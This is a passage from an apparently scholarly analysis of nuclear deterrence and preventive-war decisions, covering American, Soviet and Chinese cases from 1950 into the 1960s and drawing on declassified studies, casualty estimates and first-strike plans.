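- A surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, and the responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Even more people in allied countries would doubt that the war was just.
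- After such a war, it would be hard to build a satisfactory international order, and victory would do little to win the ideological contest.

Retaliation against American cities does not appear among these reasons. The moral objection had a limit, since Nitze's team rejected preventive war but accepted preemptive attack. They ruled out an attack unless it answered a blow that was "on its way or about to be delivered", and they wanted American forces to strike before such a blow landed if possible.

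The United States also had a large enough economic lead to rearm instead of attacking. The team put American output in 1949 at $255 billion and Soviet output at about $65 billion. The United States spent about 6 per cent of its output on its armed forces, and the team thought it could devote more than half to war, foreign aid and investment in an emergency. It was losing its atomic monopoly and had let its conventional forces run down, but its economy was in no danger of being overtaken soon. The United States did rearm after the Korean War began.

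In 1950, Nitze's team expected a dangerous period that higher spending could postpone, not the deep and inevitable decline that Copeland's theory describes. This makes 1950 a weaker test of whether nuclear weapons prevent wars between rising and declining powers.

### Eisenhower's doubts, 1953 and 1954

By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons and had tested a hydrogen bomb, so a shortage of bombs no longer explained why it did not attack the Soviet Union.

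In May 1953 a special subcommittee of the National Security Council estimated that the Soviet Union had about 120 atomic bombs and would have 300 by mid-1955. Its thousand or so medium bombers could reach any American target on one-way missions. American air defences would shoot down about 7 per cent of the attackers before they dropped their bombs, a share that might rise to 27 per cent by 1955. If the Soviet Union placed its bombs as effectively as possible, it could cause up to 9 million casualties in 1953 and 12.5 million in 1955, about half of them deaths. The subcommittee thought actual casualties might be half as high, and that the United States could still retaliate and go on to win.

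These estimates assumed a surprise Soviet first strike. An American first strike would have destroyed many Soviet bombers on the ground, so retaliation would have been smaller. But even a tenth of the maximum damage estimated for 1953 would have killed about 450,000 Americans, more than died in the Second World War. American leaders had reason to fear retaliation even though the Soviet force was small and vulnerable.

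In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device. On 8 September President Eisenhower sent his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, a memorandum about the cost of staying ahead. He feared that an endless arms race might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to start the war at the best moment they could choose. This is Powell's point that a state may fight because deterring its rival forever costs too much.

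Eisenhower was only asking a question, and that autumn he instead approved a policy that aimed to deter the Soviet Union at a cost the American economy could bear for a long time. In NSC 162/2, the National Security Council (1953) expected that both countries would eventually have plenty of atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Each would then be unlikely to prevent major atomic retaliation by the other, which could create a stalemate in which both were reluctant to start a general war. Retaliation was now a consideration in top-level policy, though mainly as a forecast.

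Preventive war came up again in May 1954, when a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious danger. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, objected that this would violate the country's founding principles and that most Americans would find it abhorrent.

Eisenhower objected that summer mainly because of what would come after victory. He asked a group of senior officers to imagine that they had destroyed the main Soviet cities within a day. They would then be responsible for a ruined and starving region from the Elbe to Vladivostok with no government, and he asked them what the civilised world could do about it. In August he told reporters that he would not even listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war.

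In December 1954 the National Security Council's Planning Board drafted a new basic policy, NSC 5440, which required the United States and its allies to reject preventive war and any act meant to provoke war. A Council report from later in Eisenhower's presidency repeated that preventive war was unacceptable to the country and its major allies.

The absence of a preventive war is harder to explain in 1953 and 1954 than in 1950, because the United States could by then do much more damage and the Soviet Union could not yet do comparable damage in return. Trachtenberg shows that Eisenhower took seriously the worry that this advantage would not last, so his refusal to act on it is more informative than a refusal by someone who had never been tempted. His stated reasons were that nuclear war would be both horrific and useless, and the evidence does not show how much of the horror came from the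 prospect of American deaths.

### The Net Evaluation Subcommittee counts the dead

From the mid-1950s the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small, secret body under the National Security Council, regularly gave the president estimates of the damage each side would suffer in a nuclear war. Kaplan's *The End of Victory* describes how its studies informed the decisions of Eisenhower and Kennedy. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) collects the main estimates. In each of the following scenarios, the Soviet Union attacked first.

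| Report | Year of the imagined war | American deaths | Deaths on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 (a forerunner) | 1957 | 3 to 10 million | Not estimated |
| 1957 | 1960 | 46 to 85 million | Not given in the released summary |
| 1958 | 1961 | 50 million | 196 million in the Soviet bloc and China |
| 1959 | 1962 | 60 million | 96 million in the Soviet Union |
| 1961 | 1963 | 48 to 71 million | 67 million in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China |

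Thermonuclear weapons and radioactive fallout account for much of the increase after 1954. The figures were probably still too low. The National Security Archive's *Long-Classified U.S. Estimates of Nuclear War Casualties During the Cold War* (2022) finds that official studies regularly underestimated deaths and destruction.

The estimates do not directly measure the retaliation probability, s. A Soviet force that had just lost most of its bombers could not have killed 50 million Americans, but even after losing 90 per cent of its striking power it could have killed several million.

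The subcommittee also compared the two sides' losses, and in 1958 it concluded that the balance of strength after the war would favour the United States. Eisenhower took little comfort from this and said there was a limit to the devastation people could endure. Dulles had reached a similar view by about the same time. According to a record from the National Security Archive, he feared that a nuclear exchange could make the whole northern hemisphere uninhabitable, and he questioned whether the United States could use its nuclear weapons on a massive scale and survive.

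By then, the risk of retaliation clearly influenced American decisions, even though the Soviet Union did not yet have a secure second strike. Its bombers sat at known bases, and its first intercontinental missiles took hours to prepare if their crews were not on alert.

### The first-strike study of 1961

John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961. In June the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded a German peace treaty by the end of the year. The treaty would have ended the Western military presence in West Berlin. NATO could not defend the city with conventional forces, so American officials had to think about what to do if they lost a battle there.

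New satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union was behind the United States in missiles, although many Americans believed it was ahead. By September, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only about twenty launch pads for intercontinental missiles. The American war plan, SIOP-62, assigned 3,423 nuclear weapons to 2,258 aircraft and missiles.

Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, thought the plan was far too blunt. If the United States used its full force, the planners expected to kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports a further 104 million projected deaths in China, which the plan would have struck even if China had stayed out of the war. The attack would have been so large that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have seen it coming and launched some of its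 weapons.

Kaysen (1961), in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, sketched a smaller first strike on Soviet long-range forces. He counted 88 aim points: 46 home bases for bombers, 26 staging bases that bombers would use on the way to the United States, and 16 points at eight missile sites. Strikes on the staging bases could wait an hour, which left 62 points for the first wave. Of these, 21 were close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both, so the first wave needed 41 bombers. Kaysen allowed for losing a quarter of the aircraft on the way, which raised the number to 55. They would fly in low from many directions, below Soviet radar, and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes. He thought the raid might kill fewer than a million Soviet people.

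Kaysen's plan envisaged a first strike after a major defeat in Western Europe, so it was not a proposal for preventive war in the strict sense. But his study is the best surviving evidence of what American officials thought a disarming strike might achieve when the balance strongly favoured them.

Kaysen thought the raid might succeed completely, or Soviet radar might detect it in time for most of the Soviet force to take off. The Soviets might also have bombers in the air, submarines at sea, or missile sites that nobody had found. He estimated that if only a few megatons reached American cities, between 5 and 13 million people would die, because a handful of large bombs could almost wipe out New York and Chicago.

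A rough calculation shows how hard complete success would have been. The planners of SIOP-62 expected an average chance of 87 per cent that at least one weapon would explode at each aim point. If Kaysen's raid had done equally well at each of its 62 first-wave targets, about eight would have escaped. Not every base held bombers ready to fly, and some surviving bombers would not have reached the United States. Still, if the chances at each target were independent, the raid would have needed a better than 99.9 per cent chance of success at each one to keep the chance of any escape below the 4 per cent threshold from the worked example.

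Government analysts had already reached a similar conclusion. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on a Pentagon study from December 1960 reports that the analysts had no high confidence that attacks on Soviet forces could prevent unacceptable damage to the United States, even if it struck first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a briefing Kennedy heard on 13 September, also warned that some Soviet long-range weapons would probably hit the United States even after a preemptive American attack.

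Kennedy was interested enough in the smaller strike to ask whether it was feasible. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr 2001) reports that on 20 September General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber force, told Kennedy that the Soviet Union might be hiding more missiles. Power said that if general war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had found the key targets. Kennedy asked how quickly Soviet missiles could take off, and learned that it would take five to ten minutes if they were fuelled and their crews were alert, and up to three hours if not.

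In October General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the existing plan and gave Kennedy no smaller option. By then Kennedy was writing privately to Khrushchev to seek a settlement. Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October, and four days later an American official advertised the country's nuclear strength in a speech. Kennedy used his advantage to make the Soviet Union more cautious and did not try to destroy its forces.

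On 20 July 1961, Kennedy was briefed on a report about a Soviet surprise attack on the United States. He asked about the damage a preemptive attack would do to the Soviet Union. After a briefing, probably this one, he remarked to his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race." The American Prospect's *U.S. Military Plan Nuclear First Strike 1963* (1994) presented short notes from the meeting, which mention a surprise attack in 1963, as evidence that military leaders had offered Kennedy a plan for an American one late that year. That claim goes too far, given the report's subject, which is known from a summary the National Security Archive later published.

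### Cuba as a test

In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The Soviet Union had sent medium-range missiles for 24 launchers and planned to add longer-range ones. It had few intercontinental missiles and about 135 heavy bombers. The American force included about 500 long-range B-52 bombers and more than 200 intercontinental missiles, according to a description quoted in The American Prospect.

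Copeland argues that the United States came close to major war in the crisis because it feared decline. On his reading, the missiles threatened to shift the balance suddenly against the United States. Kennedy responded with measures that he knew could get out of control, and he was prepared to attack Cuba if the missiles stayed. Waiting would have made an attack riskier, because the missiles would have been ready to fire. The Joint Chiefs' judgment that the missiles changed the strategic balance substantially supports part of this reading.

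Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, disagreed with the Chiefs and thought the missiles in Cuba did not change the balance of power at all. Kennedy said on the first day of the crisis that it made little difference whether a missile came from Cuba or from the Soviet Union. He later explained that the deployment would have appeared to change the balance, and that appearances matter in politics. He had also publicly warned Khrushchev not to put missiles in Cuba. This suggests that he feared a loss of credibility at least as much as a loss of military strength.

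Another objection is that the United States was building missiles faster than the Soviet Union and could expect to stay ahead for several years, so it was not declining in missiles. Copeland's picture of a leader taking risks to stop a decline fits Khrushchev, who was behind, at least as well as it fits Kennedy. The main debate in Washington was about attacking Cuba. Kennedy did not seek a war to destroy Soviet power, and he accepted a settlement when he could get one. The crisis therefore looks more like a contest in risk-taking, with a preventive motive limited to the missiles in Cuba.

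An air strike was the obvious way to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, and several of Kennedy's advisers wanted one at first. But the Air Force, as Waltz recalled, would not guarantee that a strike would destroy every missile, and a single surviving missile might have killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. Kennedy instead chose a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to withdraw the missiles.

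Kennedy also told the Joint Chiefs on 19 October that if he attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union might take Berlin, leaving him no way to respond except with nuclear weapons. Western Europe had long been exposed to Soviet attack, but an attack there could now lead to nuclear war. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, thought American superiority would keep the Soviet Union from responding. Kennedy had the same information about the military balance but did not want to test LeMay's theory.

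McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that any real political leader would see the loss of even one city to a hydrogen bomb as a catastrophic blunder. Bundy, who had taken part in Kennedy's deliberations, was making the broad claim about nuclear peace. He was writing after the event, but Kennedy's decisions fit what he said.

The records of the Cuban missile crisis fit the deterrence argument imperfectly. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If he meant nuclear war, he accepted a risk far higher than the worked example would allow. But he may have meant a smaller war or spoken loosely. Either way, fear of retaliation kept him from the most dangerous option but did not remove the danger of war.

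### When retaliation began to count

Two months before the Cuban crisis, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee gave Kennedy a report on two hypothetical wars in 1965, one started by a Soviet preemptive attack and the other by an American one. Millions died on both sides, but the subcommittee judged that the net balance would favour the United States in both wars. If leaders decide by comparing the two sides' losses, this judgment might have encouraged Kennedy to fight. His caution in October supports Waltz's view that the absolute scale of the possible loss matters more.

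For the next year's report, the National Security Council's *Oral Presentation* (1963), the subcommittee simulated a war for each year from 1964 to 1968, with the United States and the Soviet Union taking turns to strike first. It found that neither country could avoid very severe damage and high casualties, even by striking first. Kennedy concluded in September 1963 that the two countries had reached a nuclear stalemate and that preemption no longer offered an advantage.

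The prospect of retaliation influenced American choices well before the Soviet Union had a secure second strike. It was not part of the case against war in 1950, and in 1953 it was serious but not yet the main reason for restraint. By about 1958, Eisenhower and Dulles doubted that the United States could survive a general nuclear war in any meaningful sense. In 1961 and 1962, most of the Soviet force was still vulnerable, but the possibility that a few weapons would get through was enough to make a disarming strike unattractive. A high chance of limited retaliation thus produced much of the restraint that the narrow claim attributes to a secure second strike.

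The earlier restraint needs other explanations, some of which applied for longer than others. The shortage of bombs mattered until about 1952. Western Europe remained exposed to Soviet attack throughout the period, and any American attack would have endangered allies who had not agreed to it. The United States could also rearm, which made war less urgent, especially since its output was four times that of the Soviet Union. Nobody had a convincing plan for governing the Soviet Union after defeating it, and more bombs made that problem worse.

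The influence of the moral objection is harder to judge. *Historical Trends on Preemption* treats the American aversion to starting wars as probably the most important reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly. Officials from Nitze's team to Ridgway recorded the objection in secret papers, where they had little need to impress the public. Yet the same government planned to kill hundreds of millions of people if it believed a Soviet attack was coming. The objection applied to unprovoked war, and it offered little protection if leaders became convinced that the other side was about to attack.

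## American and Soviet records, 1963 to 1991: parity and Soviet decline

When Kennedy concluded in September 1963 that the two countries had reached a nuclear stalemate, the Soviet Union had only about a hundred intercontinental missiles. By 1970 it had more than the United States. For the next two decades each side had a large force, much of which was likely to survive an attack. If secure second strikes prevent hegemonic war, neither superpower should have wanted to start one in these years, even when its leaders thought they were losing ground. Many Americans thought so in the late 1970s, and Soviet leaders had much better reason to in the 1980s.

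### When the Soviet second strike became secure

The Soviet Union caught up with the United States in missiles before it caught up in warheads. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) reconstructs the Soviet force from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry. In 1970 the Soviet Union had 1,254 modern land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States had 1,054. From 1976 the Soviet Union had about 1,400. The United States was the first to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile, and the Soviet Union followed in 1974. By 1979 Soviet land-based missiles carried more than 3,000 warheads and American ones about 2,200. The United States still had more strategic warheads overall because it kept so many on submarines.

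It is harder to say when the Soviet Union had a secure second strike. Most Soviet silos from the 1960s could withstand a blast of no more than 30 pounds per square inch, and Podvig thinks such a missile force was fit only for striking first. Some Soviet commanders agreed. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) contains interviews that a Pentagon contractor held with Soviet officers and officials around the time their country collapsed. The interviewees recalled that in the 1960s the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, thought retaliation would be nearly impossible after an American attack, so he wanted to be able to strike as soon as he saw one coming. The prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, opposed this so strongly that he forbade people to discuss it.

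The Soviet quarrel over which missiles to build next became known as the "small civil war". It ended in the early 1970s with a decision to put multiple-warhead missiles in stronger silos, so that they could survive an attack and retaliate. Podvig estimates that about 300 land-based missiles would have survived an American first strike in 1979.

Grechko may have been too pessimistic about the older force. If an American attack had destroyed 90 per cent of the missiles deployed in 1970, about 125 would have been left. To stay below the 4 per cent threshold, the attacker would have needed a 99.997 per cent chance of destroying each missile, assuming the chances were independent. The Soviet navy also began deploying Yankee-class submarines in 1968, each with sixteen missiles, according to the Naval Submarine League. So the Soviet second strike was secure by about 1970 if numbers alone were enough,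 and by the mid-1970s if the missiles had to meet the Soviet planners' own standard.

### Two governments afraid of a first strike

In 1972 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev took part in a military exercise. Officers told him that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industry, and then asked him to push a button. A general who was present remembered that Brezhnev trembled and asked the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, whether this was definitely an exercise.

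The other interviews that Burr and Savranskaya published are consistent with this account. In 1968, a Defence Ministry study found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. The General Staff thought it had the advantage in a conventional war in Europe and planned to win there without nuclear weapons, but its officers doubted that a nuclear war could stay limited for long. The nuclear explanation of the long peace depends on this fear of escalation.

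Former Soviet officials had an incentive to describe their plans as defensive, but Podvig's documents support their account. The Soviet Union spent heavily on silos, early-warning radars, mobile missiles and electronics that could survive radiation. In the late 1970s it was developing a guided warhead that would have made its missiles much more accurate. It did not deploy the warhead, though a government preparing a disarming strike would probably have wanted it.

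Many Americans drew the opposite conclusion from the Soviet build-up. Paul Nitze, whose team had named 1954 as the year of danger, warned in 1976 that the Soviet Union might have the larger force left after a nuclear exchange. By the end of the decade, analysts commonly assumed that 210 Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of America's land-based missiles, and they called the coming years a "window of vulnerability". Podvig's figures show how far American intelligence had overestimated the threat.

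| | American estimate | Soviet documents |
|---|---|---|
| Typical miss distance of the improved missiles tested from 1977 | 220 to 280 metres | 350 to 430 metres |
| Strength of the hardest silos | 5,000 pounds per square inch or more | 1,500 pounds per square inch |
| Warheads on land-based missiles in the 1980s | About 10,000 by 1988 | 6,200 to 6,500 planned |

In 1991, a decade later than Americans had expected, the Soviet force barely reached the capability that had worried them. Even if their estimates had been right, American submarines and bombers could still have destroyed more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy by value.

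The late 1970s are still a useful test because the fear was real. Influential Americans believed that the balance was shifting and predicted when the danger would be greatest. The United States responded by rearming, as it had in 1950. It developed the MX and Trident II missiles and later began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence.

### The American search for an advantage

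The new American missiles are also evidence against a simple version of the nuclear explanation. If both sides could already destroy each other, more accurate missiles should have been a waste of money. Green writes in *The Revolution that Failed* that the obvious problem with mutual assured destruction is that the superpowers do not seem to have believed in it. In the 1970s the United States bought weapons that could destroy hardened silos and targeted the Soviet command system as well as the missiles. It also planned for a long nuclear war, with surveillance and communications that would let commanders choose new targets during the fighting.

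Attacks on command links might have delayed an order to fire until other weapons could destroy the missiles. Any retaliation would then have been smaller and less organised, and defences might have stopped some of it.

Green, Long, Lieber and Press all argue that American leaders had good reasons to compete in this way. Their shared argument, set out in *Just Like Yesterday*, is that a force that can survive an attack today may not survive one ten years from now. A government therefore has to keep improving its own force, and may be able to threaten its rival's.

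*Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues 2021), a debate about Green's book, includes in its notes the two most striking American estimates of what a first strike could achieve. In a 1972 analysis for the National Security Council, a first strike using existing American missiles with better warheads would leave only 35 Soviet land-based missiles. In 1976 State Department officials told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that, with the MX missile, an American first strike in the mid-1980s could destroy nearly 90 per cent of all Soviet strategic warheads, which they called reasonably close to a disarming strike.

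It was not very close by the standard Kennedy applied in 1962. The Soviet Union planned to have more than 6,000 warheads on land-based missiles alone, so a tenth of its strategic force would have been over 600. The 1972 figure of 35 missiles seems to have left out submarines. The United States eventually deployed 50 MX missiles, a quarter of the planned number.

Older accounts blamed the arms race on generals and weapons makers. Green found little sign of this in the American documents, which show civilian leaders under Nixon, Ford and Carter repeatedly choosing to compete. The political scientist Charles Glaser, one of the reviewers, replies that presidents needed the Joint Chiefs' support to get arms treaties through the Senate, which gave the military more influence than Green allows. The Soviet interviews fit the older accounts better. Former officials said the arms industry delivered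 more weapons than the armed services had asked for and resisted cuts to protect jobs.

### Tracking Soviet submarines

For much of the Cold War, the United States could find many Soviet submarines, even though submarines were supposed to be the part of a nuclear force that stayed hidden.

The U.S. Navy tracked Soviet submarines mainly by listening for them. It laid long lines of underwater microphones on the seabed and ran cables from them to stations on shore. A submarine's pumps, turbines and propeller give off steady tones. Computers at the stations sorted the incoming sound into narrow frequency bands, in which those tones stood out from the noise of the sea. This network, called SOSUS, gave a submarine's rough position. USS Nautilus' *Cold War Cat and Mouse, Part I* describes the next step, in which an American attack submarine went to the area and tried to follow the Soviet boat. The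 American submarine stayed behind, where the Soviet boat's own noise helped mask it, and recorded sounds that would identify the Soviet boat the next time.

The first Yankee submarines were easy to intercept because their missiles had a range of only 1,300 nautical miles. To threaten American cities, they had to cross the ocean, past American underwater microphones. Smithsonian Magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep* describes the USS *Batfish*'s 1978 mission to find a Yankee and follow it unnoticed through a whole patrol.

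A former senior intelligence official told Green and Long that in the 1970s the United States could have destroyed every deployed Soviet submarine "on a signal". Trachtenberg, another reviewer in the roundtable, treats this as proof that the Soviet force was much less secure than scholars had assumed. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green argue more broadly that American intelligence had important successes against submarines and mobile missiles.

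The claim is one unnamed official's recollection, and no one ever tested it. It also applies only to submarines at sea. USS Nautilus' *Cold War Cat and Mouse, Part III* explains that the Soviet navy normally kept most of its submarines in port, ready to leave in a crisis. The Americans would have had to attack the ports and more than a thousand silos at the same time as the submarines at sea. If they had missed one Yankee submarine, it could have fired sixteen missiles.

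Moscow learned about American anti-submarine methods partly from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who began spying for it in the late 1960s. In the 1970s it introduced Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could fly about 4,000 miles. The missiles could reach the United States from Arctic waters close to home, or even from port, so the submarines no longer had to pass the American listening lines. The Soviet navy put much of its effort into protecting these waters, which Western analysts called bastions. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1985) called the bastions a tribute to American anti-submarine forces and said they tied the Soviet Northern Fleet to a defensive role. By the mid-1980s the newest Soviet submarines were also much quieter.

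The United States then planned to send forces into the bastions. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes a strategy that explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a global war. Moscow could hardly have missed this, since *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (Center for Naval Analyses, 1986) concluded that any reasonable analyst would have inferred it from American public statements.

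The Maritime Strategy would have made a conventional war more dangerous, because as Soviet missile submarines sank, Soviet leaders would have had to decide whether to fire the remaining submarines' missiles before losing them too. In *Just Like Yesterday*, Avey argues that fear of this kind of unintended escalation restrains leaders from fighting conventional wars. American preparations to weaken the Soviet second strike may therefore have given both sides another reason to avoid any war.

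### Competing without fighting

The critics of the nuclear revolution accept that major war between nuclear-armed states has become less likely. Green goes further and accepts that stalemate lasted throughout the Cold War and that American leaders often said so in private. He and Glaser disagree mostly about what the competition was for and how much more of it would have changed the outcome.

Green thinks a nuclear advantage can be useful in peacetime even if it could never win a war. It can reassure allies, make the enemy spend money on protecting its forces, and leave enemy leaders unsure how well they would survive an attack. Kissinger expected American counterforce weapons to strengthen NATO and divert Soviet resources. A president could seek these benefits without believing that he could safely attack, so a state can compete hard and still be deterred.

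Glaser doubts that these benefits were worth much. He concedes that Soviet leaders had some reason to worry about their future ability to retaliate, which he and other supporters of the theory had not expected. But he thinks they kept that ability, because Soviet silos were hard to destroy when Soviet submarines were most exposed, and the Soviets had begun to deploy mobile missiles by the time the silos were in danger. A limited reduction in the damage would have given the United States little leverage, since the remaining damage would still have been far greater than anything at stake.

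Green would not be surprised if a typical great power proved willing to lose millions of people, provided that it survived the war as an organised state and its rival did not. In the worked example, this would lower the damage assigned to retaliation and raise the threshold for s. A counterforce strike that left a few dozen enemy warheads might be tempting if Green is right, but not if Bundy was right that the loss of one city would be a catastrophic blunder.

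The best way to settle this would be to find out what presidents were told about how many Soviet weapons were likely to survive an American first strike, and whether they took more risks as that number fell. If counterforce was weakening deterrence, American leaders should have shown more interest in striking first, or pushed harder in crises, when they thought the Soviet force was most exposed. If they wanted counterforce only for its peacetime benefits, they should have been about equally cautious throughout. A document naming an acceptable number of surviving Soviet warheads would also be strong evidence that counterforce was weakening deterrence.

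Historians have not produced such a document. Glaser notes that American officials rarely connected their new weapons to any estimate of how much damage the United States would still suffer. Fiona Cunningham, also in the roundtable, finds nothing in the records explaining how they expected to coerce an enemy that could still destroy several American cities. Officials who seriously meant to fight would have needed both the estimate and the explanation. Green replies that busy leaders seldom discuss such details and that the most sensitive studies, including those on submarines, remain secret. Although the available evidence is weakest on the forces that mattered most, it favours the view that leaders were deterred even while they competed.

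### A superpower retreats

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, announced in December 1988 that he would cut the armed forces by half a million troops. A year later the communist governments of Eastern Europe were falling while Soviet soldiers stayed in their barracks. Germany united inside NATO in 1990, and the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991. Soviet forces killed civilians in several of the republics, but Moscow did not fight a foreign state to keep its position.

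By Copeland's theory, this was a dangerous case, because the Soviet Union was roughly equal in military strength to its only great rival and faced a deep decline that was hard to reverse. Its government also watched the balance closely. According to a declassified American report described by Business Insider, the KGB, the Soviet security service, used a computer model called VRYAN to score Soviet strength against that of the United States. A score of 60 or more meant that the Soviet Union was strong enough to prevent an American first strike. A score below 40 meant that it was dangerously inferior, and the report suggested that a preemptive attack would follow within weeks.

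If that rule had been real policy, the Soviet Union would have tied a decision for nuclear war to its own relative decline. But the evidence for it comes from a heavily redacted intelligence report, and the Soviet interviewees said that Brezhnev had renounced preemption in 1980. The fear behind the model is better documented. Papers published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet figures worried in 1983 about a Western first strike under cover of a NATO exercise. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, disputes the common claim that this fear brought the world close to war. The Soviet position became much worse after 1983, but no attack followed.

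Economic strain explains why Soviet leaders wanted to change course. Western estimates often put their military spending at 15 to 20 per cent of output, around three times the American share. Gorbachev told the Politburo in October 1986 that the Soviet Union would lose a new round of the arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities. But economic strain doesn't explain why he chose to retreat, since expected decline is also the motive for preventive war.

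The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, whom Green quotes, attribute the Soviet retreat mainly to economic decline and the globalisation of production, which made it costly to stay outside the Western economy. They add that nuclear weapons gave Moscow a "margin of safety" that made retreat easier for many there to accept. The Soviet Union could give up its buffer of allied states because no army was going to invade through Poland again, which fits Waltz's argument about defence in depth. Green notes that scholars who otherwise disagree about the end of the Cold War, including Daniel Deudney, John Ikenberry and Kenneth Oye, also think nuclear weapons were important to the Soviet change of policy.

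Their agreement is not proof, and the timing is hard to explain. Brezhnev had the same kind of nuclear security in 1979, when he invaded Afghanistan. The Soviet arsenal was no more secure in 1988 than a decade earlier, and by some measures it was less secure because American missiles had become more accurate. Nuclear security may have made retreat possible, but something else must explain why the retreat began when it did.

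Gorbachev's ideas are the most obvious other explanation for the Soviet retreat. In January 1986 he proposed that all states give up their nuclear weapons by 2000, which would be a strange aim for a leader who thought that only those weapons made retreat safe. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev later said that Gorbachev was determined to end the arms race because he believed nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. Ideas are also needed to explain his restraint in Eastern Europe. Soviet troops had crushed a revolt in Hungary in 1956 and a reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968 without setting off a war with NATO, and nuclear deterrence would not have stopped Gorbachev from doing the same in East Germany.

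Western governments helped Gorbachev by not threatening him. When the Berlin Wall opened, President George H. W. Bush avoided any public show of triumph, partly so as not to strengthen Gorbachev's opponents. This restraint did not extend to nuclear weapons. *Negotiating Primacy (2025)* argues that Washington used the START arms talks to tip the nuclear balance against the Soviet Union, and that the 1991 treaty was a victory for the American idea of stability over the Soviet one. If Soviet leaders had needed full confidence in their future second strike before they could accept decline, this pressure should have made them more dangerous, but they signed the treaty.

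Soviet leaders still acted as if their arsenal mattered. In 1985 the Soviet Union had 99 mobile intercontinental missiles. By 1990, after giving up control of Eastern Europe, it had 321, almost a quarter of its land-based force. Whatever Gorbachev believed about Western intentions, his country kept paying for missiles that could survive an attack while it gave up nearly everything it had won in 1945.

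## The record on China, from its first bomb to 2026

The two best-documented cases of a nuclear power considering an attack on China's nuclear programme date from the 1960s, when China was poor. American officials studied strikes in 1963 and 1964, before China had a bomb, and Soviet officials threatened one in 1969, when it had a few. China's economic rise, one of the fastest on record, came later and was still in its early years when the Soviet Union retreated.

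### American plans to stop the Chinese bomb

According to one of his advisers, President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 he told the National Security Council that China would be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s on. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified files to trace how his officials responded.

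In February 1963 Paul Nitze, then at the Pentagon, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how the United States might force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. The Chiefs' options included sabotage, a naval blockade, an invasion by Chinese Nationalist troops from Taiwan, conventional air attacks on nuclear plants, and a tactical nuclear strike on one selected target. General LeMay, who had been ready to attack Cuba six months earlier, wrote in his covering memo that open military force was unrealistic because China might retaliate and the war might spread. He thought military measures would work better if Moscow took part or at least approved.

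In July, Kennedy therefore told his envoy to Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had an air strike in mind. Khrushchev showed no interest and said that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb.

In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to a site as remote as Baotou without being shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack. It required many flights, which is probably why they also suggested studying a nuclear attack.

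Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the first detailed civilian study of these ideas in April 1964. He found something wrong with each:

- American bombers would need too many flights to destroy the targets completely.
- Taiwan could not carry out its own air raid, and the United States could not hide its help.
- The United States had no agents in China who could attack the plants.
- A hundred Taiwanese saboteurs dropped by air could do great damage but not destroy a plant completely.

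Even a successful attack would set China back perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground. American intelligence might also have missed some of the targets. China might strike back at Taiwan or at American bases in East Asia.

Johnson also doubted that stopping the Chinese bomb was worth such serious consequences. In an earlier study he had argued that the bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could strike China but China could not strike the United States. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his view that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove this "basic asymmetry". The American arsenal thus made a rival's growth less frightening, as the formal models suggest it would.

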